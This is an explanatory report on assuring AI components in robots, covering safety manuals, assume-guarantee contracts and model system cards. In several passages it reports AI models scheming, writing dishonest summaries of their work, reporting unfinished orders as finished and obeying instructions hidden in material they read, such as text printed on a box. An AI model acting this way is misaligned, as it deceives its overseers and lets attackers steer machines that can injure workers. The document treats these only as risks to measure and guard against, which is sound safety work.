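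An integrator can make harm less frequent by testing the guard more often. With weekly calls and a daily automatic test that finds all dangerous faults, harm would occur about once in 7,300 years. The integrator should also have the guard record every call. At one call per robot every ten years, the fleet would produce about two calls a week. After the update it would produce 1,000 a week, so the company could notice the change within a day and return to the old version.

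The same record makes it much easier to gather evidence about the model. To claim with 95% confidence that the model calls on the guard at most once in ten years, the company needs about 30 robot-years without a call, which 1,000 robots would accumulate in 11 days. Without a guard, the company would have to show directly that the model causes harm at most once in 10,000 years, which would take 30,000 robot-years, or 30 years with the same fleet. A company that updates its model every month could realistically repeat the 11-day trial each time, provided that the guard catches the model's mistakes during the trial and conditions on site stay similar.

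The calculation assumes that the model's errors and the guard's failures are unrelated. If the new version also tends to hold boxes in front of the guard's sensor, the guard is more likely to fail when the model makes an error, and harm could be more frequent than any figure in the table.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can give a patient the wrong medicine while moving slowly, keeping its distance and using hardly any force. A guard that checks only speed, distance and force would not detect the error. The packing robot could create a similar hazard by putting two chemicals that react with each other in the same box.

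The robot policies that Chen and colleagues tested in HazardArena completed hazardous tasks like putting a power bank on a stove. A position limit could prevent this by keeping the arm away from the stove, but then the robot couldn't put a pan there either.

Integrators can sometimes restate such a hazard as a condition that a conventional device can check. A scanner could compare the barcode on the medicine with the one on the patient's wristband, and an interlock could keep the robot's gripper closed unless they match. In the packing hall, a program could look up each product code in a list of chemicals that must not travel together. The company can specify and test both checks without understanding the model. It can also remove the hazard by keeping dangerous products out of the robot's reach.

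These methods work only where somebody has labelled the objects and listed the dangerous combinations in advance. A barcode identifies the package, not its contents. In a private kitchen, a robot may have to recognise that an unmarked bottle contains bleach or that a child is about to touch a hot pan. No simple measurement can detect either hazard, so developers may turn to a second AI model to check the first.

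### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second model helps only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. In duplicate hardware this problem is common cause failure, and engineers measure it with the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's dangerous failures that have a cause common to both components. For two identical devices, either of which can bring about the safe state, a common approximation is:

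PFD ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is each device's rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the test interval. The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers failures with a common cause. With yearly tests, Reeve's position sensor has a PFD of about 0.009 on its own. A pair with no common-cause failures would have a PFD of about 0.0001, but a β of 10% raises that to about 0.001, nearly all of it from the second term.

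The same reasoning applies to learned detectors. Suppose two models each miss one worker in 1,000, the robot stops if either detects someone, and it encounters five workers an hour. In the table, β is the share of each model's misses that come from a common cause.

| β | Both models miss | Misses per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Outside SIL 1 |
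| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Outside SIL 1 |

Two models can share errors even if different companies trained them on different data, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose each model misses workers only when they are mostly hidden in dim light. This happens in 1% of encounters, and each model then misses one worker in ten. Each model's overall miss rate is one in 1,000. But even if their errors are independent within the difficult encounters, both will miss the same worker in:

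0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 encounters

This is 100 times as often as multiplying the overall rates would suggest, and corresponds to a β of about 10%.

An integrator can measure this by running both models on the same images and counting how often the second also misses a worker whom the first missed. Showing that shared errors are rare would take a lot of data. In 100,000 encounters, the first model would miss about 100 workers. Even if the second model detected all 100, the integrator could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3% of the workers the first model misses. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the second model would have to detect all of about 3,000 workers missed by the first, which would require about three million encounters.

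TR 5469 suggests making the models more diverse by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and formulations of the problem, but it leaves open how to measure whether they are diverse enough. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Such a demonstration covers only the conditions that the simulator's designers included.

Using a different kind of sensor is probably more effective. Dim light affects a camera but not an ultrasonic sensor, while thick fur may absorb ultrasound but remain clearly visible to a camera. A different sensor would help detect people, but it would do little for hazards that depend on what an object is, because an ultrasonic sensor can't tell one medicine from another.

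### Should AI ever carry a safety function?

Some safety specialists would rule out making an AI model responsible for safety, as Michael Bearman does in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). There are good reasons to agree with him about the packing hall. A certified scanner can stop the robot without recognising what has entered the zone, and an integrator needs only days to gather enough evidence about the model's demands on the guard. Making the model responsible for the protective stop would require far more evidence and add little safety as long as a scanner can do the job.

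杨 reports in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证* that Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, disagrees with this approach for robots that work closely with people. He argues that engineers can't solve the problem by making a robot too weak to hurt anyone, because it would also be too weak for useful work. The robot therefore has to use what it perceives to decide what it may touch, move or push, and the safety design has to include that reasoning.

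Agility has a commercial interest in this view, and the argument applies better to future uses than to most current ones. Velagapudi says that humanoid deployments are now concentrated in fairly structured warehouses and logistics sites, and that shops, hospitals and construction will follow. In a warehouse, the integrator can usually keep people and moving robots apart. But a robot that hands tools to a worker cannot stop whenever someone comes within reach, and the scanner can't distinguish a hand waiting for the tool from a hand about to be crushed.

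When the model can't be kept outside the safety function, the integrator can still reduce how much depends on it. If certified limits on speed and force prevent anything worse than a bruise, the model only has to prevent bruises, and its part of the safety function may need a lower performance level. This doesn't work for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, because the force needed to lift someone is also enough to injure them. Its manufacturer would have to show that the model is dependable, have a trained person control each lift, or leave the job to people.

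## How cars, railways and aircraft state the assumptions behind a reusable component

An integrator that uses a model for part of a safety function needs to know under what conditions the developer's evidence applies. IEC 61508 puts those conditions in the safety manual. Carmakers, railways and aircraft manufacturers also reuse components, and their schemes differ in who checks the conditions and how much of the earlier work an integrator may reuse.

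### Safety elements out of context in cars

ISO 26262 sets safety requirements for an "item", which contains at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator and performs a vehicle function, such as firing an airbag. A company that sells only a microcontroller cannot know every item its product will end up in, so it can develop the product as a safety element out of context (SEooC). Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier then makes justified assumptions in place of the missing information and derives its safety requirements from them.

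In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the assumptions a supplier makes about the safety requirements the vehicle will place on its component and about the design around that component. The carmaker has to confirm that these assumptions hold in its own vehicle. For example, a supplier might assume that a separate circuit cuts the power within 10 milliseconds if the component's processor stops, while the carmaker's circuit takes 20. According to the engineering company Embitel, the carmaker then analyses the impact of the difference. It can accept the difference if the safety goals are still met, change the vehicle's design, or have the component changed.

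Combining approved elements also creates new work. HCC Embedded built its network software as a set of SEooCs that customers can combine as needed. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* notes that tailoring the chosen modules results in a new set of tests.

### Application conditions in railway signalling

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic railway signalling systems, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases have three levels, which cover a device (generic product safety case), a type of installation (generic application safety case) and a single installation (specific application safety case).

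Each safety case lists safety-related application conditions, the rules that users must follow for its conclusions to hold. The supplier of an axle counter, which detects trains by counting wheels, might require that wheels exceed a certain diameter and that staff check the track is empty before they reset the counter. The signalling company can confirm the wheel size for a particular line, but it cannot control what staff do. It therefore passes the second condition to the railway, which has to put it in its operating rules.

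Whoever writes the next safety case must either show that each condition is met or pass it on in that safety case's own list of conditions. An independent assessor reviews the result. This process would suit a people detector that works only for standing or walking adults. The robot's integrator could pass that condition on to the owner of the packing hall, who would have to keep crouching workers out of the robot's reach.

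### Reusable software components in aircraft

American aviation guidance sets out the division of work in the most detail. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 20-148, covers software such as libraries and operating systems. It offers one voluntary way to comply with DO-178B, a list of objectives for developing and testing airborne software.

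For each objective, the developer states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what the integrator still has to do. Full credit means the integrator has nothing left to do for that objective. If the developer assumed a particular compiler and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses the credit that depended on the assumed compiler.

The FAA accepts a component only as part of a real project, and issues an acceptance letter once it has approved the first product or equipment that uses it. Later projects can reuse the unchanged component within its stated limits without another FAA review of its data, if no new concerns arise. The letter does not cover modified versions. An integrator that changes the component without the developer's help becomes responsible for meeting the objectives. A company that fine-tuned a foundation model would take on the same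 responsibility under a similar rule.

Two other provisions would suit AI developers. To protect its source code, a developer can place it in escrow instead of giving it to the integrator, as long as the authority can inspect it. The developer must also keep a list of everyone who uses the component and share reports of problems in service. An order to correct a safety problem in one aircraft system may end the component's reusable status everywhere.

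| | ISO 26262 | EN 50129 | AC 20-148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states the assumptions | Component supplier | Author of each safety case | Component developer, for each objective |
| Who checks them | Company integrating the component | Author of the next safety case, then an independent assessor | Integrator or aircraft applicant, then the FAA |
| What passes to the next project | Development evidence whose assumptions hold | Accepted product and application safety cases | Full or partial credit for each objective |
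| What is always redone | Check of assumptions, integration tests | Safety case for the specific installation | Integration tests, timing and memory analysis, system safety assessment |

### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Practically the same software had worked well on Ariane 4.

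One function aligned the system before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown could restart quickly after a late hold, which had happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the project kept the function so that both rockets would have the same software.

The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit after 36.7 seconds. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic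 output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The alignment function would have switched itself off about 10 seconds later.

The engineers had known that such a conversion could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning was hard to find in the project's documents, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. Lions concludes that declaring the system's operating limits would have helped reveal the conflict with the new trajectory.

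Each of the three schemes contains a step that should have caught the problem, though none of them applied to Ariane. Under ISO 26262, the supplier would have recorded the largest permitted value as an assumption, and the rocket's integrator would have checked it against the new trajectory. Under EN 50129, the limit would have been an application condition, which Ariane 5's safety case would have had to meet or pass on.

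AC 20-148 offers more chances to prevent such an accident. The integrator has to validate the developer's assumptions, and both companies have to test how the software handles out-of-range values. They also have to identify code that the new project does not use and show how they deactivate it. Deactivating unused code could have prevented the accident even if nobody had noticed the limit, because the alignment function would have been off during flight.

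Testing a component in its new conditions can expose faults that a check of written assumptions would miss because nobody had recognised and recorded the relevant assumption. Lions found that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its system simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified on their own.

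A foundation model's developer can't find its limits in a single line of code, as an Ariane engineer could. The integrator therefore has even more reason than Ariane's engineers did to test the component in the actual conditions of use.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can state these conditions more formally in an assume-guarantee contract, which consists of an assumption A about the component's environment and a guarantee G about its behaviour. The component satisfies G whenever the environment satisfies A, but the contract doesn't specify what the component will do if A fails.

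Šljivo and colleagues distinguish strong contracts, which must hold in every system the component is intended for, from weak ones, which hold only in some. A detector might have a strong contract for its response time on a required processor and a weak contract for its accuracy with each of two cameras.

When one component feeds another, the integrator can combine their contracts. To show that the whole system guarantees G under assumption A, it has to prove three implications:

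A ⇒ A₁

A and G₁ ⇒ A₂

A and G₁ and G₂ ⇒ G

The system's conditions must satisfy the first component's assumption. Those conditions and the first component's guarantee must together satisfy the second component's assumption. The two guarantees must together be enough to establish the system's guarantee. Ariane 5 failed the first requirement because it could follow its trajectory and still exceed the software's limit.

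Here is how this could work for a perception model that reports people to a robot arm's motion planner:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception model | Fixed camera, light above a stated level, adults standing or walking in clear view | Reports the nearest part of every person within 4 m, accurate to 0.10 m and never more than 0.2 s old |
| Motion planner | Reports of everyone within 4 m, accurate to 0.15 m and never more than 0.2 s old; people move at up to 1.6 m/s | The arm stops before anyone reaches it |

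The planner stops the arm when a reported distance falls below 1.6 metres. It reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm moves at up to 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With the largest error the planner allows for, the required distance is:

1.6 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × (0.2 + 0.1) + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.56 m

This is less than 1.6 metres, so the planner can meet its guarantee. The perception model's accuracy and delay are within the limits the planner assumes. The integrator must still show that the hall satisfies the remaining assumptions, for instance that nobody can step out from behind a shelf and that nobody runs.

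Now the developer releases a new perception model. If it is accurate to 0.12 metres instead of 0.10, the planner's assumption still holds and the integrator can keep all its evidence about the planner. If the new model's reports can be 0.3 seconds old, the required distance rises to 1.82 metres and the system's guarantee no longer holds. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, see this kind of check as a way to avoid reverifying a whole system after each update. Only the other components can skip reverification, since somebody still has to test whether the new model meets the old guarantee.

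The rule needs more care when components depend on each other in a loop. If the camera is mounted on the arm, fast movement blurs the images, so the perception model's assumptions must include that the planner keeps the arm slow. The planner's assumptions include accurate reports from the perception model. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by arguing one time step at a time. The arm starts at rest, so the first image is sharp. If all images so far have been sharp, the planner's next command keeps the arm slow enough for the next image to be sharp.

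### Modular safety cases

A modular safety case applies the same idea to the whole argument, including evidence that can't be written as a formula. The perception model's developer writes one module, with a claim, the context in which it applies, and the supporting evidence. The integrator's module refers to that claim instead of repeating the argument. This reference is called an away goal in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments. The integrator may rely on the claim only if the context of the integrator's module matches the context in the developer's.

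An argument written in advance may contain material irrelevant to a particular system. Šljivo and colleagues therefore link each contract to its evidence and generate the relevant part of the argument once the system is known. They demonstrated the process on a software component that automatically positions the lifting arm of two construction machines. The demonstration shows that the process can work for conventional control software, whose supplier can usually state how the component depends on its settings.

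### When the guarantee is only probable

A perception model cannot guarantee that it will report every person. At best, its developer can claim that it does so with a certain probability when A holds. If the model fails with probability ε when A holds, and A itself fails with probability δ, then:

probability of failure ≤ δ + ε

Suppose a model misses one person in 10 million when A holds, it is used in a hall with five encounters an hour, and the planner and hardware work perfectly.

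| Situation | Highest possible failure rate per encounter | Per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always holds | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| A fails unnoticed in 1 encounter in 1,000 | About 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ | Outside SIL 1 |
| A fails as often, but a monitor stops the robot in 99.9% of those cases | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The second row is a worst case, because the model may well recognise many people even when A fails. But the contract gives the integrator no evidence that it will. Making the model ten times more accurate when its assumptions hold would hardly change the second row, whereas monitoring the assumptions improves it almost a thousandfold.

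Some assumptions are easy to monitor. For example, a light meter can stop the robot when the hall gets too dark. It is much harder to monitor the assumption that inputs resemble the training data. If "resemble" means that the model answers correctly, the guarantee is true by definition and provides no information about any particular hall. If a second program rates the similarity instead, its failure rate must be known too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information unavailable during operation.

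The integrator can partly solve this by comparing new images with images from its own site instead of the developer's training data. It labels a random sample from the packing hall, measures the model's errors on it, and assumes that future images come from the same distribution. It can't verify that assumption for each image, but it can label a new sample every month and look for changes. It also needs another safeguard that can stop the robot between checks, such as a certified scanner.

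Probabilities also don't combine as simply as ordinary guarantees. Suppose a mobile robot can choose among ten aisles, each with a worker in it, and its perception model independently misses one worker in 1,000. A planner that enters any aisle that looks empty will find one with probability:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The robot therefore enters an occupied aisle in about one decision in 100, ten times the model's error rate, even though both components work as specified. This happens because the planner looks for aisles reported as empty, and so picks those where the model has missed someone. To rule this out, the perception contract would have to cover the complete set of reports used in a decision, not just the miss rate per person.

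### Two proposals for AI systems

In a research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models should help to build a system without directly controlling it. A model might turn camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and uncertainties, which conventional software can check. If the model's assumptions fail, it should output "unknown" instead of a confident guess. A simpler, verified controller takes over when the evidence no longer supports relying on the model.

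The agenda cites earlier demonstrations of some parts, such as proofs about a learned controller for emergency braking. It reports no experiment of its own and does not show that the parts work together. The open problems Zheng and colleagues list include assume-guarantee reasoning under probabilistic perception, how uncertainty passes between components, and how to renew the evidence after a model update. The packing robot's integrator would need these parts of the theory most.

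In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe. One pattern, for systems that change continually, compares each new version with the previous one and links the claims to current measurements. They suggest building a full safety case as a network of such modules.

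They tried one pattern on a system for evaluating government tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. There were no definitively correct scores, so they argued that the new process was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans, and the acceptance threshold was 5%.

The case shows that somebody can fill in the template, but it is weak evidence of safety. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If the 2.8% is the share of tenders on which the reviewers disagreed, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would extend to about 6%, above the threshold. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score. The trial did not combine modules from different companies, so it did not test whether the templates can be composed.

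Reusing an argument can also carry over a mistake. In one of the templates' examples, the argument for a new diagnostic tool's safety is that it shares its architecture with a tool hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface has changed. The Ariane project trusted its inertial reference system for much the same reason. Lee and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as the systems or their contexts differ more, so an integrator using this template would need to list the differences and test them.

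Integrators currently have few modules to combine. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that customers would benefit from component safety cases for frontier models, but that developers do not currently provide them.

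## What a safety manual for a foundation model would contain

Railway companies can build on a supplier's safety case instead of repeating its arguments. Barrett and colleagues tried to do the same with a foundation model in a trial reported in August 2026. For 12 weeks, a team of four worked on the case of a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share workspaces with people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Team members played either the expert who writes the safety argument or the manager who decides whether to rely on it.

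RobotCorp's chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. A fault in the code it wrote could injure someone long after a robot had left the factory, even though the model would not run on the robots. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim its operator does not share. The team hoped to use that safety case as one component of RobotCorp's own.

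### Why RobotCorp could not reuse the safety case

Google DeepMind's claim covered only use inside Google. It relied on assumptions about how the company oversees its own models, and a customer buys the model without that oversight.

The two companies also set different limits on harm. Google DeepMind's safety case ruled out "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean losses of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, and it also ruled out any death and more than one injury. A robot that crushed the hands of two workers would exceed RobotCorp's limit but fall far below Google DeepMind's. The safety case was incomplete even within its own scope, because its authors and later reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved.

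The team changed the plan in response. Only product developers would use the agent, the robots would have physical limits that the agent's code could not override, and RobotCorp would check the code before adding it to the product. The manager would decide only whether to pay for more safety work, and would decide on deployment later.

This trial is weak evidence about how well such a safety case would work. The company was invented, and the team had no evidence yet that the new controls were effective. The team set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm but did not derive that number. It also left harm from ordinary mistakes to a separate safety case that it did not write, although mistakes may well be the more common problem for a robot maker. The finding about reuse is better supported, because it depends mainly on the claims in Google DeepMind's document.

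Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a component safety justification with each frontier model. It would contain:

- the conditions under which the claim holds and the duties they place on the integrator;
- an analysis of how the model fails or can be attacked, with reliability figures;
- test results that help the integrator judge how capable an adversary its controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration.

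Barrett and colleagues compare the first of these to the safety manual in IEC 61508 and its railway and automotive equivalents. A developer could avoid conditions altogether by showing that its model is incapable of causing harm, or that it is aligned and therefore harmless in any setting. They expect the first argument to stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no safety case that uses the second.

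### What IEC 61508 requires in a safety manual

A safety manual need not be a single document, but the 61508 Association says the information must be available to anyone who may want to use the component. IEC 61508 lists the contents in two annexes, one for hardware and one for software.

For hardware, the supplier describes each way the component can fail and how often. The supplier also states which failures the self-tests detect, how long the component lasts, and what maintenance and testing it needs. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, a list of requirements for devices that exchange safety data over a network, adds a method for calculating the response time.

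The software annex concentrates on what could make an integrator use the component wrongly. Under the template that CASS gives assessors, the manual covers:

- the exact configuration, and the hardware and software it needs;
- the assumptions behind the claim that the software is safe to use;
- known problems, and compatibility with earlier and later versions;
- how the software handles faults, and its safe state;
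- rules that the integrator must follow when designing and running the system;
- the skills the integrator needs;
- security, or a statement that the supplier has not considered it;
- how to report faults and request changes.

This list contains no failure rates, because the standard treats software failures as systematic. An integrator cannot tell from a foundation model's weights when it will fail, and so also needs failure rates measured in tests under stated conditions. A manual for a model would therefore combine items from both annexes.

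The 61508 Association warns that suppliers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of about ten, so figures with two or three decimal places may mislead. The same warning applies to models. As with the broken wire on a humanoid, the integrator also has to judge which failures are dangerous in its own machine. A planner that stops responding is harmless when the robot is parked, but perhaps not when the robot is holding a heavy box above someone's feet.

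### What developers publish instead

The closest equivalent to a safety manual from leading AI developers is the system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Two examples from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares what the two companies publish with the main items in a safety manual. It also draws on documents about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

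| Item in a safety manual | Status | What the developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Partial | A named model and a dated card, but safeguards can change under the same name |
| Safety function and response time | Absent | No protective task for the model within a machine |
| Intended uses | Partial | Broad descriptions such as "general use" |
| Failure modes and rates | Partial | Rates for tests such as coding, which an integrator cannot apply to a robot |
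| Systematic capability | Absent | No grade under IEC 61508 |
| Restrictions on use | Partial | Blocks on risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but no limits on a robot's surroundings |
| Behaviour after a fault | Partial | An older model answers some requests, but there is no safe state for a machine |
| Safeguards the integrator must add | Partial | Descriptions of the developers' own safeguards, but no requirements for a robot |
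| Known problems | Present | Failures that remained in tests, and limits of the tests |
| Evidence for the claims | Partial | Many test results, but little about training |

The cards are detailed. The one for Fable 5 has 319 pages and includes the kind of figures a manual needs. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, quotes two of them: 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, and attackers succeeded in 0.41% of tests in which they hid instructions in material the model read while coding. An integrator could take these as a reason to test whether a robot's planner misreports its work or obeys text printed on a box, but could not apply the percentages to the robot, because its tasks are too different from coding.

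Other statements only compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls GPT-6 Astra significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. That helps a customer choose between the two, but a planner that makes half as many dangerous mistakes as its predecessor may still make one a day.

Specifying the version is harder than it looks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. The classifiers can also affect which model responds. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand over to the older Opus 4.8. If a robot packed laboratory supplies, an order for bacterial cultures might therefore be planned by a different model from the one the integrator had tested.

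Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a safeguard that limits the model's use in developing other frontier models now switches to an Opus model. The change probably made no difference to most customers, and Anthropic documented it promptly. Under the rules for a safety manual, though, the integrator would have to check whether the change affected its own use of the model.

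The evidence behind the claims is also incomplete. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's architecture, parameter count, training data or training methods. An integrator can manage without the parameter count, but to show that a second model is independent of the first, it needs to know something about the training data.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 does better on one item, because integrators can download the weights and keep the exact version they tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers across the industry adopt model cards and system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

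### A specimen manual for a robot's task planner

Suppose a developer sells a language model that decides which box a packing robot fetches next and where the robot takes it. A short safety manual for the model could look like the following example, in which the product and all figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identified version | Planner 3.2, identified by a checksum (a code that changes if the weights change), with 16-bit weights, standard prompt 12 and tool set B |
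| Tested uses | Planning for one wheeled robot in an indoor packing hall with up to 200 types of product, orders in English and trained adult staff |
| Excluded uses | Detecting people, setting speeds or stopping distances, handling medicines, working in public places, sharing an area with other robots |
| Output after a fault | "No task". If no valid plan arrives within two seconds, the robot's controller lowers the load and parks the robot |
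| Required safeguards | A certified protective stop that works whatever the planner commands and tests itself daily; a conventional program that blocks forbidden combinations of products; an interlock that lets staff enter only when the robot has stopped; a log of every intervention |
| Changes that void the claim | New weights, fine-tuning, compression, a different prompt or set of tools, or memory that carries over between shifts |
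| Period of validity | Three months, or until one of these changes |
| Notice before withdrawal | Twelve months for a planned withdrawal. The integrator must be able to pack without the planner if access ends suddenly |
| Fault reporting | The integrator reports dangerous plans within three days. The developer warns all integrators within one day of confirming a fault that could injure someone |

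The manual would list each known failure mode with its rate and the number of tests used to estimate it. The last column assumes that a robot packs 1,000 boxes a day.

| Failure mode | Failures in tests | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Possible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a route across a marked walkway | 12 in 100,000 boxes | 19 in 100,000 | Once in 5 days |
| Puts two products that react with each other in one box | 0 in 30,000 boxes | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 10 days |
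| Reports an unfinished order as finished | 40 in 10,000 boxes | 52 in 10,000 | 5 times a day |
| Obeys an instruction printed on a box | 3 in 1,000 attempts | 8 in 1,000 | Depends on how often someone tries |

The planner has no safety function, and as a class III model under TR 5469 it could not support a SIL claim. The manual instead specifies for the integrator how often the other safeguards may have to act. If the planner heads for the walkway every five days, the protective stop is needed about as often as in the earlier example of weekly calls, so the manual requires daily self-tests.

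The second failure mode shows why the developer should publish the number of tests. Finding no failures in 30,000 boxes covers only a month's work for one robot. To show with 95% confidence that the planner makes this mistake less than once in ten years, the developer would need to test about 11 million boxes without a failure. Adding a program that looks up product codes takes much less work than that testing, so the manual requires one. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI similarly added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

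Most integrators will want to write their own prompt, which voids the manual's claim. The developer could allow certain changes, such as new product names, after testing how much they affect the results. It should also supply the test cases and pass criteria so that integrators can rerun the tests, since a manual without them would cover only integrators who change nothing.

The entry on withdrawal covers a plausible event. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the models by the software company Bike4Mind, access to both stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after release, because of a US export-control directive. No developer can promise twelve months' notice of a government order. Only an integrator with its own copy of the weights would be technically able to keep its robots running.

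The manual also has to say what skills the integrator needs, and the RobotCorp trial offers tests that could help. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent although nobody understands them, so they designed tests for the manager who relies on a safety case. For example, an expert plants an error in the argument and sees whether the manager finds it, or changes one assumption and asks which claims would fail. They have not yet given these tests to anyone. For the packing robot, the expert might ask what happens to the walkway figure if the robot packs 3,000 boxes a day.

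### How long the claim should last

RobotCorp's claim covers three months, including any updates during that time. It applies to a particular combination of model version, permissions and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). If any of these changes, RobotCorp has to repeat its tests. Until the agent passes, it can propose code but cannot add it to the product.

Three months is close to the life of a model version. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. A claim with a fixed one-year term would have lasted longer than the version it described, unless customers could keep using the old version.

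The packing robot's integrator could adapt RobotCorp's rule by letting a new planner make plans while the robot still follows the old one. An integrator with 30 robots could compare the two planners on 30,000 boxes in a day, but with one robot this would take a month. If the developer released monthly updates, each version would then be replaced just as its tests finished. Because the robot doesn't carry out the new planner's plans, the comparison can't test how that planner handles their consequences, so the integrator should follow it with a period of closely supervised use.

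Even if the integrator keeps the same weights, prompt and tools, the claim should still expire, partly because the packing hall changes as new products and staff arrive. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also found that attackers keep devising ways around new models' safeguards, and that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure for instructions printed on boxes could therefore become outdated within weeks, while the figure for ordinary route errors might hold for a year if the robot's log shows no increase. It would make sense to give the two claims different expiry dates.

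How small a risk looks also depends on the period the claim covers. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm over three months becomes about 1 in 2,500 over a year and 1 in 250 over ten years, if the company renews the claim at the same level every three months. A buyer comparing two manuals has to convert both claims to the same period.

Some harm can also occur after the claim has expired. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of its robots, and suspending the coding agent does not remove faulty code from robots already sold. The company plans to trace the agent's contributions, audit the products that contain them and recall robots if necessary. The packing robot has a milder version of this problem, since two chemicals in the same box may not react until a lorry driver brakes hard.

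### Unforeseen uses, secrets and liability

Developers can object that they don't know what customers will do with a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues give this objection some support. They consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the rest of the system.

Makers of conventional components cannot foresee every use either, which is why they write their assumptions into a safety manual. A developer's manual need not cover everything its model can do. It could cover planning in packing halls and make no claim about hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues mention similar guidance from the US standards institute NIST, which refers to separate profiles for uses in particular sectors. The objection still partly applies within the chosen use, because the right conditions are hard to identify even there.

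A detailed list of weaknesses could also help attackers and competitors. If the developer of the packing robot's planner published the exact wording that makes it obey text on a box, an attacker might print that wording on one. In functional safety, CASS already requires the manual to explain the security measures the integrator must take, without requiring confidential details to be public. The 61508 Association says the full assessment report is generally confidential too. A developer could publish how often attacks succeed and which safeguards are necessary, and show the attacks only to an assessor. The same assessor could compare two models' training data without revealing either company's data to the other.

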